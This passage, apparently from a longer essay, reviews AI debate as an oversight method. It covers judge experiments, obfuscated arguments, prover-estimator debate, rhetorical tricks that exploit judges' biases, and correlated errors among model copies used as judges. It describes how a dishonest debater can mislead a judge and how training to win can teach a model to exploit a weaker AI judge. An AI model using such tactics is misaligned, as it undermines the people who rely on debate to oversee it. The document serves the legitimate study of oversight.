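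The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver infers a rule from examples and applies it to a new grid. The researchers could check automatically whether a solution was correct. They scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approved everything would do badly even if most solutions were correct.

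The researchers tested five pairs of debater and judge. They also reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the solution for itself.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
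| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, and the researchers consider 7.3 the safer estimate. Where debate helped, it did so mainly by stopping judges from approving wrong solutions. The critic could point to an input on which the code failed, or to part of a puzzle that the proposer's rule didn't fit.

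According to Elasky and colleagues, a judge gains from debate only under two conditions. The critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than a judge who sees only the solution, and the judge must treat the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the two pairings without gains, the critic was no better at this than the judge. Those judges also checked less once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise its disagreement as if it were testimony. Checking fell even further in debates without rebuttals, where gpt-oss-20B checked in only 16% of cases and Qwen3-4B in 25%.

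The evidence is weaker for the second condition than for the first. In the successful pairings, judges that saw the critic scored within 3 points of the critic. A judge that just repeated the critic's opinion would have done about as well, so the scores don't show that checking made the difference. The transcripts suggest that these judges did check, but they checked nearly as often when there was no critic. Because both conditions failed in the same two pairings, the experiment can't show what happens when only one fails.

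Rebuttals added nothing measurable. In the successful pairings, judges who read only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who read the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Narrowing could still help in other cases. When a critic opens with an input on which the code fails, the judge already has something to check, so there may be nothing left to narrow. Elasky and colleagues note that rebuttals might be useful for training debaters, which they didn't study.

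The debater models solved 60% to 74% of the problems but judged solutions correctly 76% to 91% of the time. A model that approved every solution would be right only about as often as the solver, so the models must have caught some of the mistakes made by their own copies. When critics were wrong, they had usually approved an incorrect solution. Shared blind spots would produce this pattern, but so would errors that are simply hard to see. Telling the two apart would require critics from other models.

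Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. The successful pairings were also the most capable, so the difference between critic and judge may be a proxy for overall capability.

### Obfuscated arguments

Bob won the debate about primes because he always knew which part of Alice's count was wrong. A real debater has limited computing power and may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem and credit it to Beth Barnes, who described it in 2020 after it came up in experiments.

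One example is a very large number that is the product of two primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. Nine of these claims are true and one is false. Bob knows this, but he has to guess which one is false. If he guesses correctly, Alice divides that range into ten more. After six rounds, his chance of guessing correctly every time is one in a million, and for a number with hundreds of digits Alice can continue for hundreds of rounds.

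In this example the judge could run the Miller–Rabin test himself. The problem is more serious when Bob has good reason to think that a mistake exists but can't show the judge why. The judge can't take Bob's word for it, because a dishonest Bob could claim there was a mistake in any long, sound argument. Being as capable as Alice doesn't protect Bob either, since she doesn't need to know where the mistake is.

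One solution is to make Alice write out her whole argument in a form a human could check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a version of this in 2024. For the software, the author would have to document how and why every piece of code works, which loses the main advantage of narrowing.

### Prover-estimator debate

In the newer proposal by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true, but doesn't have to find the mistake. Alice then chooses one of Bob's probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. In the last round, a human judges a claim simple enough to check.

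Alice earns points when she correctly says whether Bob's probability for a claim is too high or too low, and loses points when she is wrong. Before the last round, Bob's error is the difference between his probability for the claim and the probability implied by his later estimates for its parts. In the last round, it is the difference between his probability and the human's judgement. Rewards are larger in later rounds, so an honest Alice can recover her earlier losses when Bob's estimates finally conflict with one another or with the human's judgement.

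In the example of the large number, Bob can say that it is almost certainly not prime, and that each of the ten ranges has a 90% chance of containing no factor. Both statements are consistent with exactly one range containing a factor. Alice can't tell which range it is, so she can't improve on Bob's 90% estimates. Challenging them earns her nothing on average, so she no longer benefits from the mistake being hidden.

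This protection can also make the procedure reject a true argument. Suppose that the number is prime and Bob is dishonest. He can give the same estimates. All ten of Alice's claims are true, but she can only show that he was 10 percentage points too low on one of them. With a thousand ranges, he would need to be only a tenth of a point too low on each. If an argument fails whenever any one of its many parts fails, the procedure can't distinguish a true version from a false one, and it rejects both.

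An honest Alice is therefore guaranteed to be able to win only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes to the probabilities of its parts change the conclusion only slightly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. To erase that majority, Bob would have to cast doubt on a quarter of the favourable studies. However many studies there were, he would have to be wrong by an average of about 25 percentage points on each favourable one, and Alice could expose an error of that size.

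Alice must also be able to answer every smaller claim correctly, and the human must judge the last round correctly. Bob needs more computation than Alice, and the amount grows exponentially with the number of claims in each round, so she can make only a few per round. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but nobody could build him by the proof's method, because it needs the true answers and finding them would take an exponential amount of computation. Finally, training must reach an equilibrium in which Alice does as well as she can against a Bob who responds well to her strategy. If all these conditions hold, Alice answers correctly with high probability.

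The result is theoretical and concerns average payoffs, so the judge can still be wrong in a particular debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' first version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which they corrected in a version dated July 2026. Only the guarantee that an honest Alice can win depends on stability. Without stability, a suitable Bob can still defeat false arguments on average, but true ones may lose too. Mathematical proofs are difficult for this method because one false step can ruin the whole proof. The researchers suggest that debaters could write proofs that a computer can verify, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

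## Inferring the truth from who argues better

A judge who can't check an argument can still see how well each debater argues. Goldman thinks this can justify a homeowner's trust in the surveyor who answers every objection. But the inference relies on a difference in expertise, and two copies of one model have the same expertise. The judge of their debate therefore needs another reason to trust the copy that argues better.

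### From performance to expertise to truth

In Goldman's inference, the homeowner first infers from the surveyor's better replies that she has more expertise, then infers from her expertise that her conclusion is more likely to be true.

He takes the first step because greater expertise best explains what he has seen, though she may just be a practised debater. Quick, smooth replies suggest that the surveyor had already thought about her rival's points, so Goldman mentions them as a further sign of expertise. He considers this sign much weaker, because a well-coached witness can reply smoothly without knowing more.

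Irving and colleagues illustrate the first step with the game of Go. An amateur watching two professionals play can't evaluate their moves, but he can see who wins, and the winner is probably the better player.

Suppose a Go program plays a copy of itself from a position in the middle of a game, and White wins. The two players are equally skilled, so the most likely explanation is that White started with the better position. An amateur who sees the result has learned something about a position he couldn't evaluate himself.

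The judge of an AI debate could reason the same way. The debaters are equally skilled, so if one does better, its side was probably easier to defend. If true answers are usually easier to defend than false ones, that side is probably the true one. Goldman doesn't discuss copies, so this is an adaptation of his argument.

The adapted argument fails completely if true answers are no easier to defend than false ones. Goldman's argument would still have some force, because a surveyor's good performance would be a sign of expertise, and experts tend to choose the right conclusion. A copy with an assigned side hasn't chosen its conclusion, so its good performance would be no evidence that the conclusion is true.

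The judge also must know what counts as a good performance under the rules. In competitive debating, a speaker loses credit for leaving an argument unanswered. In Irving and colleagues' game, a debater only has to expose one flaw and can ignore the rest of its opponent's case. A judge who counted unanswered points might therefore pick the wrong winner. Irving and colleagues suspect people will find this rule unnatural. If a debater makes one emotionally convincing point and one misleading point, the judge may still believe the first after the opponent has exposed the second. The last statement in a debate also goes unanswered, however weak it is, because no turns remain.

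### How much equal skill helps

A toy model with invented numbers gives a rough idea of what the judge gains when the debaters are equally skilled. Let the margin be the amount by which the true side outperforms the false side:

margin = truth advantage + skill difference + noise

The truth advantage is how much easier the true answer is to defend, and here it is 1. The skill difference is positive if the more skilled debater argues the true side and negative if it argues the false side. The noise covers everything else, such as which arguments the debaters happen to think of, and follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The true side wins if the margin, which is the sum of these three terms, is above zero.

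| Debaters | Rhetorical advantage of the false side | True side wins | Likelihood ratio of a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal skill | 0 | 84% | 5.3 |
| Skill differences with a standard deviation of 2 | 0 | 67% | 2.1 |
| Equal skill | 1 | 50% | 1 |

Two copies of a model are equally skilled, so the true side loses only when the noise is below −1, which happens in 16% of debates. A judge who starts at even odds should therefore be 84% confident that the winner is right. When skill varies, the winner is often just the better debater, and the judge should be only 67% confident.

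This comparison is a little unfair to human experts because, in the model, a debater's skill is unrelated to the side they defend. If skilled experts tend to choose the right side, as Goldman supposes, a human expert's win counts for more than 2.1.

A larger win is stronger evidence that the winning side is true. Between copies, the true side is 7.4 times as likely as the false side to win by a margin of 1, but only 1.2 times as likely to win by 0.1. With the skill differences in the table, the true side is only 1.5 times as likely to win by 1.

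The false answer may have a rhetorical advantage, perhaps because it is simpler or because the judge already believes it. A rhetorical advantage of 1 would cancel the advantage of arguing for the truth, so a win would not be evidence that the winner is right. If the rhetorical advantage were 1.5, the true side would win only 31% of debates, and the judge would do better to believe the loser. This can happen even when the debaters are equally skilled, because the advantage comes from the answer being defended.

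### Are lies harder to defend?

Irving and colleagues used a small game about handwritten digits to test their claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Two players using the same search method saw an image of a digit. One claimed the correct digit and the other claimed a wrong one. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time to the judge, an image classifier that received only those pixels, until they had revealed six.

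The honest player won on 88.9% of images, even though an image counted as a loss if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. The classifier that judged the debates identified only 59.4% of digits when it was shown six random pixels. The honest player's advantage depended partly on a rule that made the liar name its digit in advance, which stopped it from changing its answer during the debate. Without that rule, the honest player won on 74.4% of images.

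The honest player's success also depended on what evidence it could show. Most of the successful lies were claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this to a rule that players could reveal only pixels belonging to the digit. Revealing an empty spot where an 8 would have ink would help refute the claim that a 5 is an 8, but the rule didn't allow it.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested the claim with language models, the best of which was GPT-4-Turbo. They used the same kind of task as Michael and colleagues, with verified quotations from a story the judge couldn't see.

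To make a debater more persuasive, the researchers had it write up to 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the one a judge would probably find most convincing. That model hadn't read the story or seen the correct answers, so it chose based on persuasiveness rather than truth.

Human judges chose correctly in 88% of debates between copies of the strongest debater, compared with 78% under consultancy and 60% when they had only the question and the two answers. AI judges scored 76%, 54% and 48% in the same three conditions.

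Khan and colleagues also held a tournament between 20 debaters, which they made from four models by varying how the arguments were selected and revised. They rated each debater using Elo, a measure of playing strength from chess, once for defending correct answers and once for defending incorrect ones. Debaters had higher ratings when they defended correct answers, and the gap was larger for debaters that were more persuasive overall.

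This gap corresponds to the truth advantage in the toy model. If a debater's rating is 200 points higher when it argues the correct side, it should win about 76% of its debates on that side against a copy of itself arguing the incorrect one. Khan and colleagues then ran debates between copies on a new set of questions, and the judge was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

Selecting for persuasiveness made the judge more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy, where the model has no opponent. It helped consultants more when they defended a wrong answer than when they defended a correct one. Khan and colleagues suggest that developers had already trained the models to argue well for correct answers, which left more room for improvement in arguing for incorrect ones.

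The result may not extend far beyond these conditions. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which it was right. Some of the advantage may also come from the models' earlier training in honesty, which handicaps the lying side. Long training to win debates could remove that handicap, but Khan and colleagues only selected among arguments that existing models produced.

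Their figures also don't isolate how well judges infer the truth from the debaters' performance. A judge who reads a decisive quotation has checked some evidence directly, so the 88% combines direct and indirect justification. And a good argument helps only a judge who can recognise it, so the size of the truth advantage depends on the judge as well as the debaters. When three AI models judged the same debates, GPT-4-Turbo was more accurate than Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo.

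### Judges who already have an opinion

Few people have an opinion about a science-fiction story they haven't read, but on other questions the judge may already believe the false answer. Irving and colleagues worry about such questions because people tend to rate an argument by whether they like its conclusion. In the toy model, this tendency would give the false side a rhetorical advantage.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks do. Someone who believes in masks can easily misjudge that claim. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against each claim, citing sources that the researchers supplied, and the judge could ask them questions.

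Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while under consultancy it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The sceptics improved about as much as the others in debate, from 62.0% to 69.0%. But they also improved under consultancy, from 59.3% to 64.3%, and the difference between their final scores under debate and consultancy was not statistically significant.

Judges with mainstream views gained the most from debate over consultancy, because debate misled them less often. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. By subtraction, they switched from a wrong answer to a right one in about 15% of both. So the opponent helped mainly by stopping a bad case from succeeding, and a single adviser corrected mistakes about as often.

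The 70.1% accuracy overstates how much the debates helped, since these judges were right 63.2% of the time before reading anything. The true side may also have had better sources to cite, because the researchers took the correct answers from claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. Having better sources is a real advantage of the truth, but only on questions that somebody has already researched.

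Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments gave judges less information. The two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued only from the model's existing knowledge, and about half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. These debates raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%.

The percentages imply 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. The improvement is statistically significant, but 53 out of 92 isn't reliably better than guessing. If judges who started at even odds were right 57.6% of the time, a verdict would have a ratio of about 1.4, which corresponds to a truth advantage of about 0.2 in the toy model.

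Khan and colleagues' human judges did far better than this when debaters could use verified quotations, and Rahman and colleagues' judges, whose debaters cited sources, came in between. This pattern is only suggestive evidence that truth is easier to defend when debaters can point to documents, because the three experiments also differed in their questions, their models and how much the judges knew beforehand.

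Carro and colleagues also had several AI models judge the debates. These are the results for six of them when the researchers didn't assign them a prior belief:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

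Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, are statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B would have done much better without the debate. Carro and colleagues think that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks, and most of these judges had probably learned the answers in training. But that doesn't explain why Gemma-3-4B got worse. It relied on its own knowledge until two stronger debaters gave it arguments it couldn't assess.

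In another condition, the researchers instructed AI judges to hold a true or a false belief about the general topic. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 follow its assigned belief more closely. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. But debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with the false belief from 3.5% to 20.2%. As Carro and colleagues admit, this is weak evidence about how models revise beliefs, because they told the judges both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change their minds if the reasons were good enough.

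### Confident verdicts

In the toy model, a clear win is better evidence than a narrow one. If judges can tell clear wins from narrow ones, they should be right more often when they feel sure. Khan and colleagues found this with human judges. When the researchers discarded every verdict given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and accuracy on those was 94%.

Carro and colleagues found a weaker version of the same pattern. Across their single-judge debates and a group in which judges also discussed the case, 61.3% of verdicts were correct. Of the verdicts given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, 74.0% were correct. Raising the threshold to 85 left only 27.6% of the verdicts and barely improved accuracy, to 75.0%.

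Some of these judges may have been confident because they already knew the answer, so the results don't establish that a judge can recognise a clear win in the arguments. They also don't establish a fixed relationship between confidence and accuracy. Khan and colleagues' judges were underconfident in debates, whereas Rahman and colleagues' judges were overconfident, especially when they claimed to be more than 80% sure.

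### Four rhetorical tricks

A debater can also win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) used detective stories to measure how much this matters. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused the innocent character whom readers most often suspected. The judge hadn't read the story, but both debaters knew all of it and were told not to invent facts.

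Each debate had six turns. The debaters described the case, made their accusations and then rebutted each other. Liu and colleagues had a language model generate one plain debate for each of four stories, and then rewrite one side's accusation and rebuttal using one of four tricks:

- *Anchoring* exploits people's tendency to stick to the first thing they hear. The debater built its later argument around information it had introduced early.
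- *Verbosity* exploits the tendency to take length for quality.
- *Fallacies*, such as false dilemmas and hasty generalisations, exploit the tendency to overlook bad reasoning.
- *Jargon* exploits the tendency to think that technical language is a sign of expertise.

The researchers applied every trick to each side of every story, in two versions, which made 68 debates in total, including four plain ones. Testing each trick on both sides let them separate its effect from the effect of being right.

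Each of the 369 human judges read one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit. The tricks shifted verdicts toward the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The side that spoke first won 67% of debates when it used a trick and 50% when its opponent did, and the 8.6-point shift is about half of that difference.

Liu and colleagues couldn't establish that any particular trick works. The estimated effects were 11.1 points for verbosity, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies, but too few judges saw each trick for any of these effects to be statistically significant. The differences between the tricks could easily be due to chance. The verbose speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so some of their effect may have come from that reason rather than their length.

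The tricks were also selected for their effect on AI models, so they were not a fair sample of rhetoric. Before recruiting anyone, Liu and colleagues showed each altered debate to six models. They kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict in favour of the trick and none changed against it. Otherwise, they generated a new version. The average trick that a model might try would probably have less effect on people than these did. But training a debater to win would also select the tricks that work, and could select from many more of them.

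Suppose the true side wins 84% of debates between copies, as in the toy model. If only the false side used a trick, and that trick would win it 58.6% of otherwise even debates, the true side would still win about 78%. Its ratio of wins to losses would fall from 5.3 to 3.6. A judge who didn't know about the trick would be somewhat overconfident, but the winner would still probably be right.

These judges had much less of an advantage to lose, since they were right only roughly 52% of the time overall. They were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat the gap as an effect of speaking order. But the order was the same in every version of a story, and the culprit's accuser spoke first in only two of the four stories, so those two may have been easier. Either way, the truth had almost no advantage in these stories,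 even though both debaters had the same evidence, equal opportunities to reply and the same tricks available.

Of the 242 judges who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other things, like motive or opportunity. The stories with the clearest physical evidence may have been the easiest to judge, so this doesn't prove that judges would do better by focusing on it.

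### A market for demeanour

Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warns about judging experts by how they come across when they speak. Brewer thinks demeanour is an especially poor guide where people can sell it for a lot of money. His examples are the sophists of ancient Greece and the modern business of expert testimony in adversarial courts. A lawyer who can choose among several experts will prefer one whom jurors find convincing, so jurors can infer less from a convincing manner about what the expert knows.

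Training a model to win debates could create a similar market. The reward depends on the verdict, so training reinforces whatever wins, whether a decisive quotation or a confident tone. Irving and colleagues admit that training a highly capable AI to be convincing sounds dangerous. They considered rewarding both debaters for being honest, but this would require defining honesty, and debaters who no longer had to compete could agree on a consistent set of lies. They also point out that other kinds of training can teach a system to fool whoever rewards it.

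Using two copies of one model removes part of Brewer's problem. An expert witness may win because she was coached better than her opponent, but the copies have had the same training. A smooth manner that helps both equally doesn't affect who wins. The judge still has to worry about tricks that help a false answer more than a true one. For example, a debater with a weak case might gain more from jargon because it has more flaws to hide.

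Khan and colleagues' experiment resembles a small market of this kind, since they selected arguments for their effect on a judge. This selection made consultants more misleading and debates more informative. That is encouraging, but choosing the best of 16 arguments favors exploiting a judge's weaknesses much less strongly than long training does. Carro and colleagues mention later work in which debaters trained against a weaker AI judge learned to exploit that judge.

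A debater who expects to lose has a particular reason to try something misleading. Irving and colleagues compare this debater to a Go player who is behind and starts a large fight. The fight will probably make the final score worse, but the gamble is worth taking because only winning counts. In the toy model, the false side wins 16% of debates between copies, but it would win 31% if it could double the noise without changing anything else. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge could give scores instead of naming a winner, so that a debater who gambled and lost badly would be penalized.

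Each debater's opponent can copy its tricks or expose them. If the opponent copies a trick and both sides gain equally from it, the margin between them doesn't change, but the judge may be left with worse evidence. For example, if two long speeches full of jargon doubled the noise in the judge's verdicts, the true side would win only 69% of debates instead of 84%, and its ratio of wins to losses would fall from 5.3 to 2.2.

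Exposing a trick ought to work better than using one. Irving and colleagues propose telling the judge to penalise misleading behaviour that the other debater has pointed out. They also want statements to be short, so that manipulating the judge takes several turns and the opponent has time to object. A copy might be good at spotting its opponent's tricks, since it could have used them itself.

Liu and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this reply. When the language model rewrote one side's speeches, the researchers left the other side's as they were in the plain debate, so no opponent pointed out a trick. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of unanswered tricks, which might be smaller if the opponent could respond.

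Judges who noticed the tricks were less likely to choose the side that used them. The 88 who correctly identified which side had used one chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. But only 30% of judges identified the right side, and they answered after giving their verdicts, so some may have rejected a side for other reasons and then found it easy to call that side biased. An opponent who pointed out the trick during the debate would help more judges notice it, though it isn't clear how many would then change their verdicts.

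But the dishonest debater can make the same accusation. If each copy accuses the other of hiding behind jargon, the accusations don't help the judge unless he can check them. He can easily see whether a speech is padded or leaves its terms undefined, but to recognise a fallacy he has to follow the reasoning, and he turned to the debaters' performance because he found that difficult. Liu and colleagues suggest borrowing checklists from the courts, so that judges would have to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies separately before deciding who won.

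## Agreement among copies

The judge of an AI debate can start ten more copies of the model, give them no side to defend, and ask each one which answer is right. If all ten choose the same answer, that is some evidence for it, but the judge also needs to know how much stronger that evidence is than one copy's answer.

### The guru and his clones

If a novice gives some credence to everyone who does better than chance, it seems he must side with the larger group. Goldman discusses a model by Lehrer and Wagner in which each additional believer moves the novice further towards that group's opinion. Goldman's main counterexample is a guru with blind followers, whom he also calls clones. The followers hold the same opinions as the guru, so they are exactly as reliable, and the model would arguably give each of them as much weight as him, even though their agreement is no further evidence that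 he is right. Similarly, a rumour doesn't become more credible because more people repeat it.

Goldman shows this with likelihood ratios. Let X stand for "the first expert says H" and Y for "the second expert says H". The first expert's opinion has the ratio

P(X | H) / P(X | not H)

If the second expert also says H, the ratio for the two opinions together is

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

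The second bracket is what the second opinion adds. It compares how often the second expert agrees with the first when the first is right and when the first is wrong. A perfect follower always agrees, so the bracket is 1 divided by 1, and the joint ratio is the same as the guru's alone. An unreliable follower is no better. If he agrees with the guru 40% of the time whether the guru is right or wrong, the bracket is 0.4 divided by 0.4, which is also 1. The second opinion adds something only if

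P(Y | X and H) > P(Y | X and not H)

The second expert can add a little evidence even if she shares many of the first expert's mistakes, provided she would have avoided some of them, so their opinions don't need to be fully conditionally independent.

A large group can count for less than a small one. Suppose a thousand perfect clones say A, two experts who formed their opinions independently say B, and everyone is right 80% of the time. The clones count as one opinion, which favours A by 4 to 1. The two experts favour B by 16 to 1, so the novice should favour B by 4 to 1. Goldman gives the example of creationists. Even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he wouldn't think a novice justified in siding with them, because he assumes that creationists depend more on their opinion leaders.

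### When two copies agree

The model in the earlier example is right 80% of the time on questions with two possible answers, so one copy's answer has a ratio of 4. The value of a second copy's agreement depends on how often that copy repeats the first copy's errors.

Suppose each copy gets 20 out of 100 questions wrong, and the second copy repeats 70% of the first copy's wrong answers. The two then give the same wrong answer to 14 questions. The second copy's other 6 mistakes are on questions the first copy got right, so both are right on 74. The copies are therefore 74/14, or about 5.3, times as likely to agree on an answer if it is true as if it is false.

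| Share of the first copy's errors that the second repeats | Both right | Both wrong | Joint ratio | Judge's confidence, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent) | 64% | 4% | 16 | 94% |
| 50% | 70% | 10% | 7 | 88% |
| 70% | 74% | 14% | 5.3 | 84% |
| 90% | 78% | 18% | 4.3 | 81% |
| 100% | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |

If the second copy repeats every error the first one makes, its agreement gives the judge no more evidence than the agreement of followers who believe whatever their guru says. If it repeats 70% of those errors, its agreement raises the judge's confidence by only four percentage points. The copies would then disagree on 12 questions in 100, and on those the judge would have an even chance of picking the right answer.

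Asking ten or a hundred copies does little more than show the judge what the model usually answers. A single copy may make a chance mistake that most copies wouldn't, and asking several removes mistakes of that kind. But if the model's usual answer is wrong on 18 questions out of 100, a judge who goes by the majority can't get more than 82 right, however many copies he asks.

### Coady's objection

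Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that going by the numbers is often a bad idea but rejects Goldman's reason. He attributes to Goldman a "non-independence principle", by which, in effect, a novice who has already heard one person should ignore the agreement of anyone who isn't independent of that person. Coady argues that this principle isn't true in general. He thinks Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption and finds the supporting examples unconvincing. He ends with a qualified defence of going by the numbers.

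A follower's agreement could be evidence if he chose his guru carefully. Suppose half of all gurus are right 90% of the time and the other half only 50%, and the novice can't tell which kind he is listening to. The guru's opinion is then about 2.3 times as likely to be right as wrong (0.7 divided by 0.3). Suppose also that careful people are four times as likely to follow a good guru as a bad one. When the novice learns that a careful person follows this guru, he should become 80% confident that the guru is a good one. The guru's opinion is now about 4.6 times as likely to be right as wrong, even though the follower only repeats it.

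A copy doesn't choose which model to resemble, so its resemblance to the first copy isn't evidence that the model is reliable. It has the same weights because somebody started it, and a bad model is just as easy to copy as a good one. If well-informed engineers picked this model over its rivals, their choice might be some evidence that it is reliable, but running more copies doesn't add to that evidence.

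Goldman also records John Pollock's suggestion that a novice with no evidence to the contrary may treat experts' opinions as independent. This would make it easier for the novice to rely on how many experts agree. But the judge of a debate between copies does have evidence to the contrary, since he knows that the copies have the same weights.

### How often copies repeat a mistake

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) asked language models to decide which of two responses was better. They randomly sampled several verdicts from the same model and compared the majority verdict with the correct one. They also estimated the correlation between the verdicts' errors, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means the verdicts are always wrong together.

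On LLMBar, a set of 419 comparisons designed to mislead judges, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. If a model is right 80% of the time, a second copy would then repeat about 96% to 98% of the first copy's errors for Qwen3 and 73% to 76% for MiniMax. The joint ratio for two agreeing copies would be about 4.1 for Qwen3 and 5 for MiniMax, compared with 4 for one copy and 16 for two independent sources.

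Extra votes barely mattered, as one would expect from such correlations. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This example is weaker evidence than it looks, because adding independent votes should lower the accuracy of a judge that is right less than half the time. Predictions of accuracy across all the same-model juries are better evidence. Those that assumed independent errors were typically off by 8 points on LLMBar and 9 points on a second set of comparisons, but the typical error fell below 1 point once Yang and colleagues allowed for the correlation.

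The correlations may be lower on ordinary questions, because LLMBar deliberately includes tempting wrong answers. They may also differ for larger models, as the Qwen3 models had at most 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). Still, a judge most needs a second opinion on questions with tempting wrong answers, and a second copy usually gave the same opinion as the first on those questions.

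### Asking a different model

A different model's agreement ought to be worth more than a copy's because its weights are different, but when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random from the three wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking.

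Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and even two strangers might choose the same one. But unless a judge can tell which questions have a tempting wrong option, two models that agree on a wrong answer mislead him just as much whether they chose it because it was tempting or because they had learned the same falsehood.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same basic design, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after they allowed for company and design. According to Kim and colleagues, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If that trend has continued, a second opinion from another leading model is worth less now than it was a few years ago.

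The judge also can't always tell whether two models are really different. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models. A judge who consulted both might mistake what was effectively one opinion for two.

These percentages can't go straight into the table of joint ratios because they describe which wrong answer two models choose when both are wrong, and leave out how often the second is wrong when the first is. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) defines a measure that covers both. Among pairs of answers with at least one error, it measures how often both models give the same wrong answer. For the two copies above that share 70% of their errors, this would be 14 out of 26, or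 54%. For independent copies, it would be 4 out of 36, or 11%.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Shared errors may not explain the whole shortfall, because weaker models can also outvote the best one. A judge who doesn't know beforehand which model is best can't simply rely on it.

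In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) reduced that problem by using only strong judges. They had 16 small language models decide whether solutions to mathematical, scientific and general questions were correct, with 64,824 verdicts per model. They then tried all ten possible panels of three from the five most accurate models. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. That 0.06-point difference could easily be chance, especially since the panel was the best of ten. If three judges were each right 89% of the time and made independent errors, their majority vote would be right about 97% of the time.

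Going by the published accuracies, all five judges came from two model families, Phi-4 and Qwen3, so the panels were less varied than they might have been. The judges also had the reference answer, so many of their mistakes may have come from comparing answers badly rather than from false beliefs about the subject.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared Jev, a model designed for making decisions, with a panel of three language models. On 82 of 83 questions that Jev got confidently wrong, the panel's median verdict was the same wrong answer. The answer key may have been mistaken on some of these questions and the models right. But if the key was correct, a judge who checked Jev's answer against the panel's would almost never have found the mistake.

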